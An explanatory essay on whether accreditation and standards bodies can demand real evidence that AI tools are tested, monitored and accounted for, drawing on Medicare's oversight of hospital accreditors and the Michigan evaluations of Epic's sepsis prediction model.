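# Accreditation as a governance lever for AI: whether standards bodies can require proof of testing, monitoring and accountability

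## What accreditation is, how it differs from law, and what counts as evidence

Accreditation is a formal judgment by a recognized body that an organization meets a published standard. Hospitals, universities, testing laboratories and firms that audit factories all seek it. The practice long predates computing. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) reports that American engineering societies have written safety standards for over a century, and that by the early 1920s more than 500 million products a year carried the label of Underwriters Laboratories, a private tester of fire safety.

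Accreditation might also be used to govern artificial intelligence. Hospitals, banks and employers use software that ranks and predicts, and many people want whoever builds or runs it to test it, monitor it and make someone responsible for it. A hospital that assessors already visit every few years could, in principle, have to show them how it checks its AI tools too. The assessors and the committees that write standards already exist, and organizations already pay for both. It is much less clear that anyone in this system can insist on real proof when an organization would rather submit neat paperwork.

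### Four roles

Several organizations stand behind a certificate on a wall, and each has a different power.

A standards body writes the requirements. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva, which publishes standards such as ISO 9001, on quality management, but issues no certificates and lets nobody use its logo in connection with one. A certifier audits an organization against the standard and states in writing that the organization meets it. An accreditation body checks whether the certifier's auditors are competent and whether the certifier is impartial enough for its certificates to be trusted. The certificate matters only if an outside payer, buyer, insurer or government treats organizations that have it differently from those that don't.

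Canada has tried this arrangement on AI. MacCoon's *Piloting conformity assessment for responsible AI* describes a trial by the Standards Council of Canada, the national accreditation body. The Council acts as accreditor, the accounting firm EY Canada acts as assessor, and ATB Financial, a bank, submits its own AI processes for assessment. EY assesses them against the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. ATB joined voluntarily, so the trial lacks a customer or regulator who would turn the bank away without a certificate.

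The value of a check depends partly on who controls the checker. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers every procedure for showing that a product, organization or person meets a requirement. It classifies assessors by their relation to the thing they assess. A hospital that assesses itself is a first party, and a purchaser who intends to use the product is a second party. Only an assessor who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user is a third party. A consultant who works on the hospital's behalf and under its control is still a first party. The same applies to a consultancy that an AI developer hires to review its model if the developer keeps control of the work.

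Accreditation bodies also need oversight. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), each member state appoints a single national accreditation body or relies on another state's. The body operates as a non-profit public authority and may not sell consultancy or own shares in the certifiers it assesses. The people who assess a certifier may not decide whether to accredit it. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate the national body, and their European association publishes the results.

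Elsewhere, an accreditation body's authority may not come from government. ISO/IEC also lists contracts and market acceptance as possible sources. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) as the international umbrella group on 1 January 2026, according to the notice now at the head of IAF's *What is certification?* (2021). A certifier can generally operate without accreditation. ISO advises companies to check whether a certifier is accredited, but adds that an unaccredited one may still be reputable.

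### One word, two meanings

In health care, "accreditation" means a judgment of the hospital itself, made by an accreditor such as the Joint Commission in the United States. In Australia, an independent assessor judges each hospital about every three years, and all hospitals, public and private, must pass, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Accreditation of health service organisations*. In international standards, this judgment would be called certification, because "accreditation" is reserved for judgments about certifiers, laboratories and other assessors. When the consultancy PUBLIC surveyed eleven schemes for Ofcom (2023), the British communications regulator, it first had to list both meanings.

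The remedy is to keep two names. An accreditor judges an operating organization such as a hospital. An accreditation body judges the judges.

The difference matters if, for example, an AI tool in an emergency department starts to miss very sick patients. A hospital accreditor can visit the ward and ask about it. An accreditation body deals with the certifier, so it would ask whether the certifier sent competent people and did the job properly. If the certifier has lost its competence or seriously breached its obligations, European Union rules oblige the accreditation body to restrict, suspend or withdraw the accreditation. That would affect the hospital only indirectly, and its patients later still.

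### Accreditation beside statute

McAllister divides regulation into making rules, monitoring whether people follow them, and correcting those who don't. Private bodies can do all three, but their authority comes from a different source than a government regulator's, and most of the other differences between them follow from this.

| | Accreditation and certification | Statutory regulation |
|---|---|---|
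| Source of authority | Consent and contract, sometimes with a state mandate behind them | Legislation |
| Coverage | Organizations that apply | Everyone within the law's terms, willing or not |
| Power to get documents | Whatever the agreement allows; refusal puts the status at risk | Legal powers to demand records; refusal can be an offence |
| Sanctions | Suspension or loss of status | Fines, prohibition and, for some breaches, criminal penalties |
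| Revision | A committee amends the standard | A legislature or agency goes through formal lawmaking |
| Who pays | Usually the organization under assessment | Mostly taxpayers, often with fees from industry |
| Public accountability | Varies widely; many reports stay confidential | Published law, elected oversight, public-records rules |
| Appeal | The body's own procedure, in some systems with recourse to a court | Administrative review and the courts |

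The main weakness of the approach in the left-hand column is that a firm can leave a voluntary program, as McAllister points out, whereas a statute binds a hospital whether or not it agrees. This also limits an accreditor's power to get documents. An accreditor can write into its agreement that the hospital must hand over its AI test results, and it can withdraw accreditation if the hospital refuses, but that threat is only as strong as the hospital's desire to stay accredited. A regulator with a statutory power of inspection doesn't depend on that desire.

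Loss of approval is also the only formal sanction most private programs have, and some hardly use it. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, had spread to 55 national associations and thousands of companies, yet McAllister found that it had rarely, if ever, revoked a company's status in twenty-five years. The Forest Stewardship Council, whose label marks timber from well-managed forests, shows that the sanction can work. Certifiers in its program have lost their accreditation, and forestry companies have lost their certificates. Those losses hurt because campaigners publicized them and some buyers had committed to certified wood, so much of the pressure came from outside the program.

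Private standards have a reputation for keeping up with technology better than legislation does, partly because a committee can amend a standard without waiting for a parliament. Legal scholars have also long complained that American rulemaking has become slow and rigid. But committees that seek consensus among many countries aren't quick either. ISO and IEC published the first edition of their conformity assessment vocabulary in 2004 and the second in 2020. A sixteen-year gap may be acceptable for definitions, but it is too long for requirements for testing AI.

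The company under audit often chooses and pays the auditor, and researchers who study financial accounting have identified many ways this biases the result. Competition on price makes the problem worse because shorter audits cost less. McAllister cites an observer who followed a major auditing firm through garment factories in Asia and saw brief visits with too few interviews and too little inspection.

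Legislation doesn't automatically fix this, because American regulators often rely on private firms to do the checking too. ACUS's *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation by the federal government's advisory body on administrative procedure, covers such programs for imported food, children's products and medical devices, among others. In those programs, the regulated company generally hires and pays its own assessor. The recommendation's remedies include requiring assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and requiring companies to change assessors after a set number of assessments. It also calls for more rigorous and more independent checks on more dangerous products.

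Private accreditation is usually less open than law, though it doesn't have to be. People can read a statute for free but may have to buy a copyrighted standard. Standards for assessors can also include confidentiality rules that keep findings from the public, so ACUS urged agencies to write their own reporting rules. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, however, publishes data on assessment outcomes and keeps registers of accredited services.

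Rights of appeal are just as uneven. EU member states must set up procedures for challenging an accreditation decision, including legal remedies where appropriate. Someone who suspects a company's ISO certificate is false must first complain to the certifier that issued it. ISO offers to help the parties talk but does not guarantee a resolution.

### Where a voluntary program gets its force

The most direct way to make accreditation binding is a law that refers to the program. Section 121 of the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require certain online services to use accredited technology, meaning technology that Ofcom, or somebody it approves, has found accurate enough at detecting terrorist or child sexual abuse content. An outside assessor can judge the technology, but the legal obligation comes from Parliament. McAllister calls this "harnessing": a government builds a private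 standard or check into its own regime and relies on it. European product law does this with notified bodies, the assessors that member states designate to check products before sale. According to ACUS, American agencies generally keep their legal authority when they use private assessors, so the assessor reports its findings and the agency decides whether to act against the company.

Buyers and funders can impose requirements without a statute. McAllister cites a 2007 study in which more than half of the top firms across eight sectors imposed private environmental requirements on their suppliers. A company that wants to sell digital technology to England's National Health Service fills in a questionnaire about its product, and the local health provider then makes its own assessment before buying. In Australia, a contract, funding agreement or license may oblige a health service to hold accreditation,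 according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Accreditation to national safety and quality standards*. The United States combines law and funding. Under a rule known as deemed status, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, treats a hospital accredited by an approved private body as meeting Medicare's own conditions.

Unlike a law, a purchaser's demand is only as strong as the purchaser's bargaining power, and a small rural hospital buying software from a very large vendor may have almost none.

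Courts give standards a third, weaker kind of force. When a patient sues a hospital for negligence, the court considers whether the hospital took reasonable care, and a published standard can serve as evidence. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction for claims against suppliers of products, NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, compliance with industry standards "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive." Victoria Vance, a lawyer interviewed for Relias Media's *Joint Commission standards cited by lawyer?*, says some courts have accepted the standards of the Joint Commission, a hospital accreditor, as one source of evidence on the standard of care, and that defendants have several ways to rebut them.

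A judge has less reason to use an AI standard than a hospital standard as the measure of reasonable care, because many AI standards were published before engineers had settled practices or a long record of accidents to learn from. Insurers can act without a court ruling. If an insurer believes a certificate predicts fewer claims, it can charge certificate holders less or refuse to cover those without one. But it needs claims data to know whether the certificate does predict fewer claims, and there will be little data for new AI tools.

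### Six levels of evidence

Suppose a standard requires a hospital to test its AI tools before use, monitor them afterwards and name a person accountable for them. The hospital in this example uses a triage tool that reads a patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes on arrival at the emergency department, then marks the patient "see now" or "can wait." When an assessor asks for proof that the hospital meets the standard, the hospital could offer evidence at any of six levels, from a signature to patient outcomes.

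The easiest evidence to produce is an attestation, a signed statement with no outside check. (ISO/IEC uses "attestation" more broadly, for any statement of conformity, and calls the self-issued kind a declaration.) For example, the chief medical officer might sign a page stating that the hospital tested the tool and reviews it monthly. The signature proves that a named person has accepted responsibility and will have to explain themselves if the statement turns out to be false. But the officer could be lying, or could have mistakenly assumed that the software vendor had done the testing, and the signature would look the same.

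Policies and documents come next. The hospital hands over a twelve-page AI policy, an organization chart and the vendor's test report. From these the assessor can learn only what the hospital intends, including how many missed patients it would tolerate before switching the tool off, if that is written down. A hospital can buy a template policy in an afternoon, and the vendor may have tested the tool on patients in another city.

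Operating records are harder to produce on demand. Logs, committee minutes and incident tickets carry dates, and an assessor can compare them. If the March minutes record a decision to change the alarm threshold but the software's history shows no change until June, the assessor can ask the hospital to explain the gap. A hospital determined to cheat can still backdate records. Genuine records can also measure the wrong thing, which is probably a more common problem. Suppose the hospital logs only the patients whom the tool marked "see now." The log may show that 60 of 80 alarms were right, but it contains nothing about the sick patients whom the tool told to wait.

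Documentation-based assurance relies on policies and records alone, and much auditing goes no further. McAllister reports a concern that auditors work mechanically through checklists and miss the true state of the organization. The Australian Commission describes accreditation as testing "whether relevant systems are in place," but a hospital can have all those systems in place and still use a tool that doesn't work.

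Interviews and observation help an assessor learn how staff use a tool in practice. She might ask a triage nurse what happens when the tool disagrees with him, then watch him work for an hour. She may discover that the nurses stopped looking at the screen weeks ago, which no policy would have revealed. But people behave differently when they are watched, especially if they knew the assessor was coming, and an hour is a small sample. The nurse also can't report an error he never noticed. If the tool misses one sick patient in three and those patients deteriorate after leaving his department, he may sincerely believe that it works well.

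An outside test can detect that. The assessor runs the tool on 2,000 past visits, 100 of which involved a critically ill patient. The vendor reported a catch rate of 90 percent, but the tool catches 70 of the 100. Allowing for chance, the true rate for patients like these probably lies between about 60 and 79 percent, so the vendor's figure doesn't hold at this hospital. With only 10 critically ill patients and 7 caught, the range would run from roughly 35 to 93 percent, too wide to rule out the vendor's figure.

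Even a good test provides limited evidence. The hospital may have chosen which records to hand over, or the vendor may have supplied a different version of the tool from the one used on the ward. The test also doesn't account for the nurse, who might catch some of the patients the tool misses. Its results can also become outdated. ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about what has already happened, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about future use is plausible. A test on last year's visits verifies last year's performance. If the hospital's thermometers or mix of patients change, performance may decline even though the software stays the same, a problem known as drift.

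Testing is expensive too. PUBLIC's survey for Ofcom found that a high level of assurance often requires technical tests, which need datasets, a test environment and qualified engineers. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme for computer security offers two grades at different prices. The basic certificate relies on a self-assessment that an assessor approves, and "Plus" adds an on-site technical audit.

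Outcome data come closest to measuring what people care about, such as whether critically ill patients reached a doctor sooner after the tool arrived and whether fewer of them died. Minutes of meetings can't show that. But outcomes have many causes and arrive late. If deaths among these patients fall from 20 one year to 15 the next, the tool may not be the reason. Yearly counts of that size often differ by five or more through chance alone, and a mild flu season or two extra nurses on the night shift could also contribute to the drop. A bad tool may not affect outcomes for as long as alert staff make up for its failures. A hospital can also improve its figures by changing how it records a death. So outcome data don't replace the outsider's test, even though they come last on the list.

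A standards body could require any of these six levels of evidence, but the evidence is hard to obtain because different parties hold it. The hospital, as deployer, has the patient records and the nurses. The developer has the model, its version history and its training data. A hospital accreditor has an agreement with the hospital but none with the developer, so it has to seek the developer's test data through the hospital's purchase contract, and a vendor with plenty of other customers can refuse. The hard part is therefore finding someone with the power to make an unwilling developer or deployer produce evidence of the testing itself, not just written policies.

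## Medicare and hospital accreditors: how a voluntary program became nearly compulsory

Medicare has more power to demand proof than anyone else in American health care, because few general hospitals could stay open without its payments. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, can stop paying a hospital that breaks its health and safety rules. But CMS leaves much of the checking to private accreditors, which gives them some of Medicare's financial power over hospitals even though no hospital is obliged to hire one.

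### How deemed status works

To stay in Medicare, a hospital must substantially comply with the program's conditions of participation, which cover matters such as nursing, infection control, patients' rights and medical records. Under section 1864 of the Social Security Act, state agencies inspect hospitals for the federal government. Under section 1865, if the government finds that an accreditor's requirements meet or exceed Medicare's conditions, it must treat hospitals that pass them as meeting Medicare's conditions. Those hospitals have deemed status and skip the state's routine inspection.

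The accreditor needs CMS's approval first. *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts* (2026), a final rule CMS published in June, sets out the process. The accreditor submits its standards, inspection procedures, training materials and finances. CMS takes public comments for 30 days, watches one of the accreditor's inspections, and has 210 days to decide. Approval lasts up to six years. Between 2017 and 2021, CMS received 22 applications and returned every one because the standards fell short of Medicare's. Nine accreditors currently have approval and, according to CMS (2026), inspect more than 9,000 health-care providers a year.

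Accreditors generally return to a hospital every 32 to 36 months for a full inspection, called a survey. The surveyors interview staff, watch them at work and read patients' records. The visit is supposed to be a surprise, because a hospital that knows the date can bring in extra nurses, clear the corridors and tidy its records. But CMS found that some accreditors gave up to an hour's notice or let hospitals block out inconvenient dates. Some facilities could guess that a visit was close because the accreditor had contacted them about a payment. The new rule forbids any notice before the team arrives.

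Surveyors grade each breach they find by severity. A standard-level deficiency breaches part of a condition but doesn't seriously threaten care. A condition-level deficiency substantially limits the hospital's ability to provide adequate care, or harms patients' health and safety, and the hospital can lose its place in Medicare as a result. If a breach has caused or is likely to cause serious injury or death, surveyors declare "immediate jeopardy" and the hospital must act at once.

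The hospital then writes a plan of correction, and for serious deficiencies the surveyors come back to check. CMS observers found that some accreditors didn't enforce their own deadlines for hospitals to get back into compliance.

From January 2015 to September 2023, CMS expelled only 58 accredited facilities of all kinds for unresolved safety problems, or between six and seven a year. More than 12,000 facilities had deemed status in 2019, so the risk of expulsion in any year was about one in 2,000. The rate could be this low because the threat of expulsion led hospitals to fix their problems in time, or because surveyors missed the problems.

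Some accreditors have been slower to act than Medicare. CMS cites a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* investigation of three accredited hospitals with patient-safety problems. Medicare had expelled two of them, but the accreditor did not change their accreditation, and they could continue to advertise it. In 2024 CMS proposed requiring accreditors to revoke a facility's accreditation within five business days of learning that Medicare had expelled it.

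### Why so few hospitals refuse

A hospital can turn down accreditation and keep its Medicare payments if it has the state agency inspect it against the same Medicare conditions. Roughly a quarter of American hospitals do this. Hospitals can't do without Medicare, and most qualify for it through accreditation.

Accreditation is popular partly because states and insurers also reward it. Joint Commission Resources' *Toolkit for New Accreditation Professionals* (2024) lists several concrete benefits, though the list is also marketing, since the publisher is an affiliate of the largest hospital accreditor. Some states accept accreditation in place of their own inspection, or require it. In some markets, insurers won't pay a hospital or admit it to their networks without accreditation. Accreditation may also make liability insurance cheaper. A hospital that dropped it might therefore stay in Medicare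 but still have to make new arrangements with its state and insurers.

The state route has its own drawbacks. One organization that commented on the CMS rule called the state agencies "deeply underfunded and overextended." Another noted that some facilities use an accreditor for their first inspection, to get into Medicare, and then switch to the state. Switching saves them the accreditor's fee, and their ability to leave limits what an accreditor can demand.

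### Does accreditation improve care?

Lam and colleagues published the best-known comparison in the *BMJ* in 2018. They used Medicare records for about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or older at 4,400 hospitals, of which 3,337 were accredited and 1,063 relied on state inspection. The patients had been admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common types of surgery. The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, then compared deaths and readmissions within 30 days.

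| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience (stars out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals readmitted somewhat fewer of their medical patients than state-inspected hospitals did. Fewer of their medical patients also died, but that difference missed the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. Death and readmission rates for surgical patients did not clearly differ, and patients were slightly happier at the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

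Accreditation would prevent four deaths per thousand admissions, a lot of lives, if it caused the whole gap in medical deaths. But the gap may instead reflect which hospitals choose accreditation. Those hospitals tend to be larger and more urban. Researchers can adjust for size and location, which are on record, but they can't easily adjust for how well a hospital is managed or how much spare money it has. A well-run hospital might both seek accreditation and readmit fewer patients without one causing the other. Only a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to accreditors or state inspectors could fully rule this out.

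The study also includes no uninspected hospitals, because state inspectors visit the comparison group and enforce the same Medicare conditions. So a difference of zero wouldn't show that inspection is useless, since both kinds might help equally. Lam and colleagues tested whether private inspection works better than state inspection, and any advantage seems small.

Comparing hospitals with themselves is one way to avoid the selection problem. Barnett, Olenski and Jena did this in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2017, using Medicare admissions at almost 2,000 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared the weeks when Joint Commission surveyors made an unannounced visit with the three weeks before and after. Among patients admitted during a visit, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, against 7.21 percent in the surrounding weeks. The hospitals were the same throughout, so the kind of hospital that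 seeks accreditation can't explain the gap. Staff probably took more care while surveyors were in the building, so the visits may have helped slightly, but that extra care seems to have been missing for the other 150 or so weeks in the cycle.

### What state inspectors found when they went back

CMS used to check the accreditors' work by having state inspectors do their own full survey of a hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's, without knowing what the accreditor had found. In fiscal year 2019, they did this at 99 of the 3,332 deemed hospitals, or about 3 percent.

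From these visits CMS calculated a "disparity rate," the share of repeat surveys in which the state found at least one condition-level deficiency that the accreditor had missed. A survey with five missed deficiencies counted the same as a survey with one. CMS was supposed to include only deficiencies that had probably existed when the accreditor visited.

| Type of facility | Repeat surveys, 2019 | Disparity rate |
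|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 13 | 46% |
| Outpatient surgery centers | 67 | 34% |
| Hospices | 32 | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8% |

These are the most recent figures, because CMS suspended the repeat surveys during the pandemic and has now abandoned them. The hospital rate had fallen five points from the year before, but with only 99 surveys, a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

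The rate depends on how often there is a serious problem to miss. From 2017 to 2019, state inspectors found condition-level problems 57 times in 369 surveys of home health agencies and hospices, and accreditors had missed 50 of them (88 percent). In 363 surveys of hospitals, including psychiatric ones, inspectors found such problems 185 times, and accreditors had missed 158 (85 percent). Home health agencies had a lower rate, at 8 percent, because inspectors found fewer serious problems there, and there is no sign that their accreditors caught a larger share.

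Accreditors and hospitals objected mainly to the timing, because a hospital can change a good deal in 60 days and the state's visit may reveal a problem that wasn't there before. Commenters also complained about the burden of two full surveys in two months, and about state agencies that interpret the same conditions differently. That last complaint matters because two state teams inspecting the same hospital a month apart would presumably disagree sometimes too. Without knowing how often, it's hard to say how much of the 42 percent is the accreditors' fault. I doubt these objections fully account for a miss rate of 85 percent, but they do mean the true figure could be quite a bit lower.

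The June 2026 rule replaces the repeat visits with direct observation, in which government observers accompany the accreditor's team. The new "process disparity rate" is the number of Medicare conditions the team failed to examine, as a percentage of those it should have examined. The rate averaged 10 percent across 11 hospital surveys in a pilot in 2018 and 2019.

The new rate doesn't show an improvement on the 42 percent, because it measures something else. A team can examine every condition and still overlook the problem, and the new rate wouldn't count that miss. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best surveyors when they expected observers. It says the pilot eased this concern because the same surveyors rarely appeared twice, but even an ordinary surveyor may be more thorough when a government official is watching.

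Direct observation revealed problems that a repeat visit couldn't. Some accreditors treated parts of the survey as a series of yes-or-no questions. Some kept to a fixed timetable even when a finding called for more investigation, or spent so long briefing managers that they had too little time to observe care. Surveyors sometimes accepted a spoken assurance of compliance without checking a document or watching staff do the work. With an AI tool, a surveyor could likewise accept a manager's word that the hospital monitors it monthly.

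### Selling advice to the hospitals they judge

Hospitals pay the accreditors that evaluate them, and four of the nine approved accreditors also sell advice. This can include a mock survey, a rehearsal for the accreditation survey. The Joint Commission sells consulting through Joint Commission Resources, which promises in its toolkit that customers for its publications and courses get no special treatment in accreditation.

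CMS is concerned that an accreditor that also sells advice might overlook deficiencies at a client's hospital to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more. CMS asked for public comments in 2018 and received 128, which split about evenly. Accreditors and the facilities that bought their advice mostly saw no conflict. They argued that internal firewalls separate accrediting from advising, and that nobody understands an accreditor's standards better than the accreditor. The second argument has some merit, since outside consultants may not have access to those standards. But the other five accreditors offer this kind of education for free, so the paid version doesn't seem essential.

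CMS's argument is mostly about incentives. In 2018 it described the idea that accreditors favor their consulting clients as a hypothesis and asked what information might prove or refute it. It has firmer evidence of individuals' conflicts of interest. It recently came across two cases in which a surveyor also worked for a facility that their accreditor was judging. Accreditors' board members are often senior executives at accredited hospitals.

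CMS proposed restrictions on accreditors in February 2024 and finalized most of them in the June 2026 rule. An accreditor may not sell advice to a facility before its first survey, during the 12 months before a repeat survey, or in response to a complaint the accreditor has received about the facility. It may sell advice without limit during the first 24 months of each three-year cycle. An accreditor's owners, surveyors and other employees must stay out of surveys of facilities in which they or their close family have an interest. An accreditor that scores badly under direct observation must submit a correction plan, which CMS will publish.

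The rule does not take effect until 16 June 2027. It keeps the basic arrangement, in which each hospital chooses and pays its accreditor.

### Could an accreditor tie AI requirements to payment?

Section 1865 lets accreditors require more than Medicare does. An accreditor could require every hospital it accredits to test its AI tools on its own patients before use. It would have to submit the new standard to CMS, which checks that additions don't conflict with Medicare's conditions. So far, the Joint Commission has only issued guidance and planned a voluntary AI certification (Joint Commission, 2025).

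If an accreditor added a standard requiring test results for AI tools, and a hospital refused to provide any for its triage tool, the accreditor could withdraw accreditation. The hospital could then ask for a state inspection, which applies only Medicare's conditions. If it passed, Medicare would keep paying. The hospital could also apply to another accreditor that has no AI standard. Either option would be inconvenient, and the hospital might lose an insurance contract, but the accreditor couldn't stop Medicare payments by itself.

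The new rule will make this way out easier to spot. Accreditors will have to copy Medicare's conditions into their standards word for word and list any additional requirements separately. CMS sensibly wants hospitals to understand what Medicare requires, but the separate list will also let a hospital's lawyers see quickly that the AI standard is one of the additional requirements.

Much therefore depends on whether Medicare's conditions cover AI. As of December 2026 none appears to address it by name, though the evidence is indirect. CMS lists eight core areas that every state survey covers: the governing body, patients' rights, emergency preparedness, quality improvement, medical staff, nursing, medical records and infection control. None is specific to AI, but the list isn't the full set of conditions. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported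 that in June 2026 the health sector was still asking the federal health department for help with governing and evaluating AI tools. CMS has since proposed changes to the participation requirements for 21 types of provider and supplier, according to Cedar News' *CMS Proposes Rolling Back Hospital and Nursing Home Requirements* (2026). Because the proposal is a rollback, it is unlikely to include a new duty to test software.

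The general conditions can still apply to a bad tool. One requires hospitals to run a quality program that uses data to find and fix problems in care. If surveyors discovered that the triage tool kept sending critically ill patients back to the waiting room, they could cite the hospital under that condition, and the harm to patients could make the deficiency condition-level. But surveyors would have to discover the failure first, and the condition doesn't clearly require the hospital to have run a local test that would reveal it.

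To make Medicare payment depend on AI testing, CMS would probably have to write a condition that requires it. Accreditors would have to adopt that condition and state inspectors would enforce it too, so a hospital couldn't avoid the requirement by switching between them. The process would not be quick. The rule on accreditors, for example, took 28 months from proposal to publication, and hospitals and accreditors then had another year before it applied.

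## The Epic sepsis model: what a local test found that the vendor's figures did not show

Medicare's conditions don't clearly require a hospital to test an AI tool on its own patients, so most of the evidence on such tests comes from hospitals that chose to run them. The best-documented case concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing.

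Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, built an alert for sepsis. The Epic sepsis model uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. The model came with Epic's records software, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

### What Michigan found

Epic's information sheet gave the model an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

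In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at Michigan Medicine published their own test of the Epic sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, 2021), about 7 percent of which involved sepsis.

| Measure | Meaning | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Chance that a patient with sepsis outscores one without | 0.63 |
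| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases that the model flagged | 33% (843 of 2,552) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% (843 of 6,971) |
| Alert burden | Share of all hospitalizations with an alert | 18% (6,971 of 38,455) |

Tech Brew (2021) wrote that the model was "only correct 63% of the time," a common misreading of the AUC. The other three measures are closer to what a nurse would notice. Staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The model issued no alert for 1,709 patients with sepsis.

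Doctors had already spotted many of the cases that the model missed, and many that it caught. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time. The model therefore flagged about 38 patients for each one whom an alert might have helped.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and theirs. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Because the model used antibiotics as an input, its score could go up after a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, and the model would get credit for predicting sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

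*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, changing only which scores counted. With every score up to discharge included, the AUC was 0.87 and the model caught 79 percent of cases. With only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.62. When scores from after the first sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis were also excluded, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and the model caught 20 percent of cases. Some of this drop would probably happen with any model, because an early prediction has less data to work with, but a hospital buying an early-warning tool wants to know how accurate its early predictions are.

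### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. It also told the Pew Charitable Trusts, for *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and overlooked two published studies of the model.

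The choice of threshold explains the false alarms better than the missed cases. Michigan used a score of six, which a hospital committee had chosen from Epic's recommended range of five to eight. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more patients with sepsis. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, since it only compares patients' scores with one another.

The complaint about tuning is stronger, because hospitals differ. The first version of the model had fixed weights, though, so a hospital could change the threshold but not retrain the model on its own patients.

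Epic had a stronger case on the definition of sepsis. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts. An accurate information sheet could therefore still mislead a hospital that wanted warnings before its doctors had noticed anything.

Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom the model might have helped. Whether that benefit justifies almost 7,000 alerts depends on how much time each alert takes and what else the staff could do with that time. To judge this, a hospital needs to know both how many patients the model might help and how many alerts it produces.

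Like the Michigan test, a wider analysis found that the sepsis model performed below the range Epic had reported. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools and got an average AUC of 0.65 for sepsis, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* (2026). Performance also varies a lot between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the original model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

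### The revised model

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. Epic had started work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use, which STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* called "a major shift."

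*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had each trained it locally. The new version beat the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases at each one.

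| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, and Emory's results would not have shown this. That figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the share caught to about 42 percent, though no alert could have come much earlier for them.

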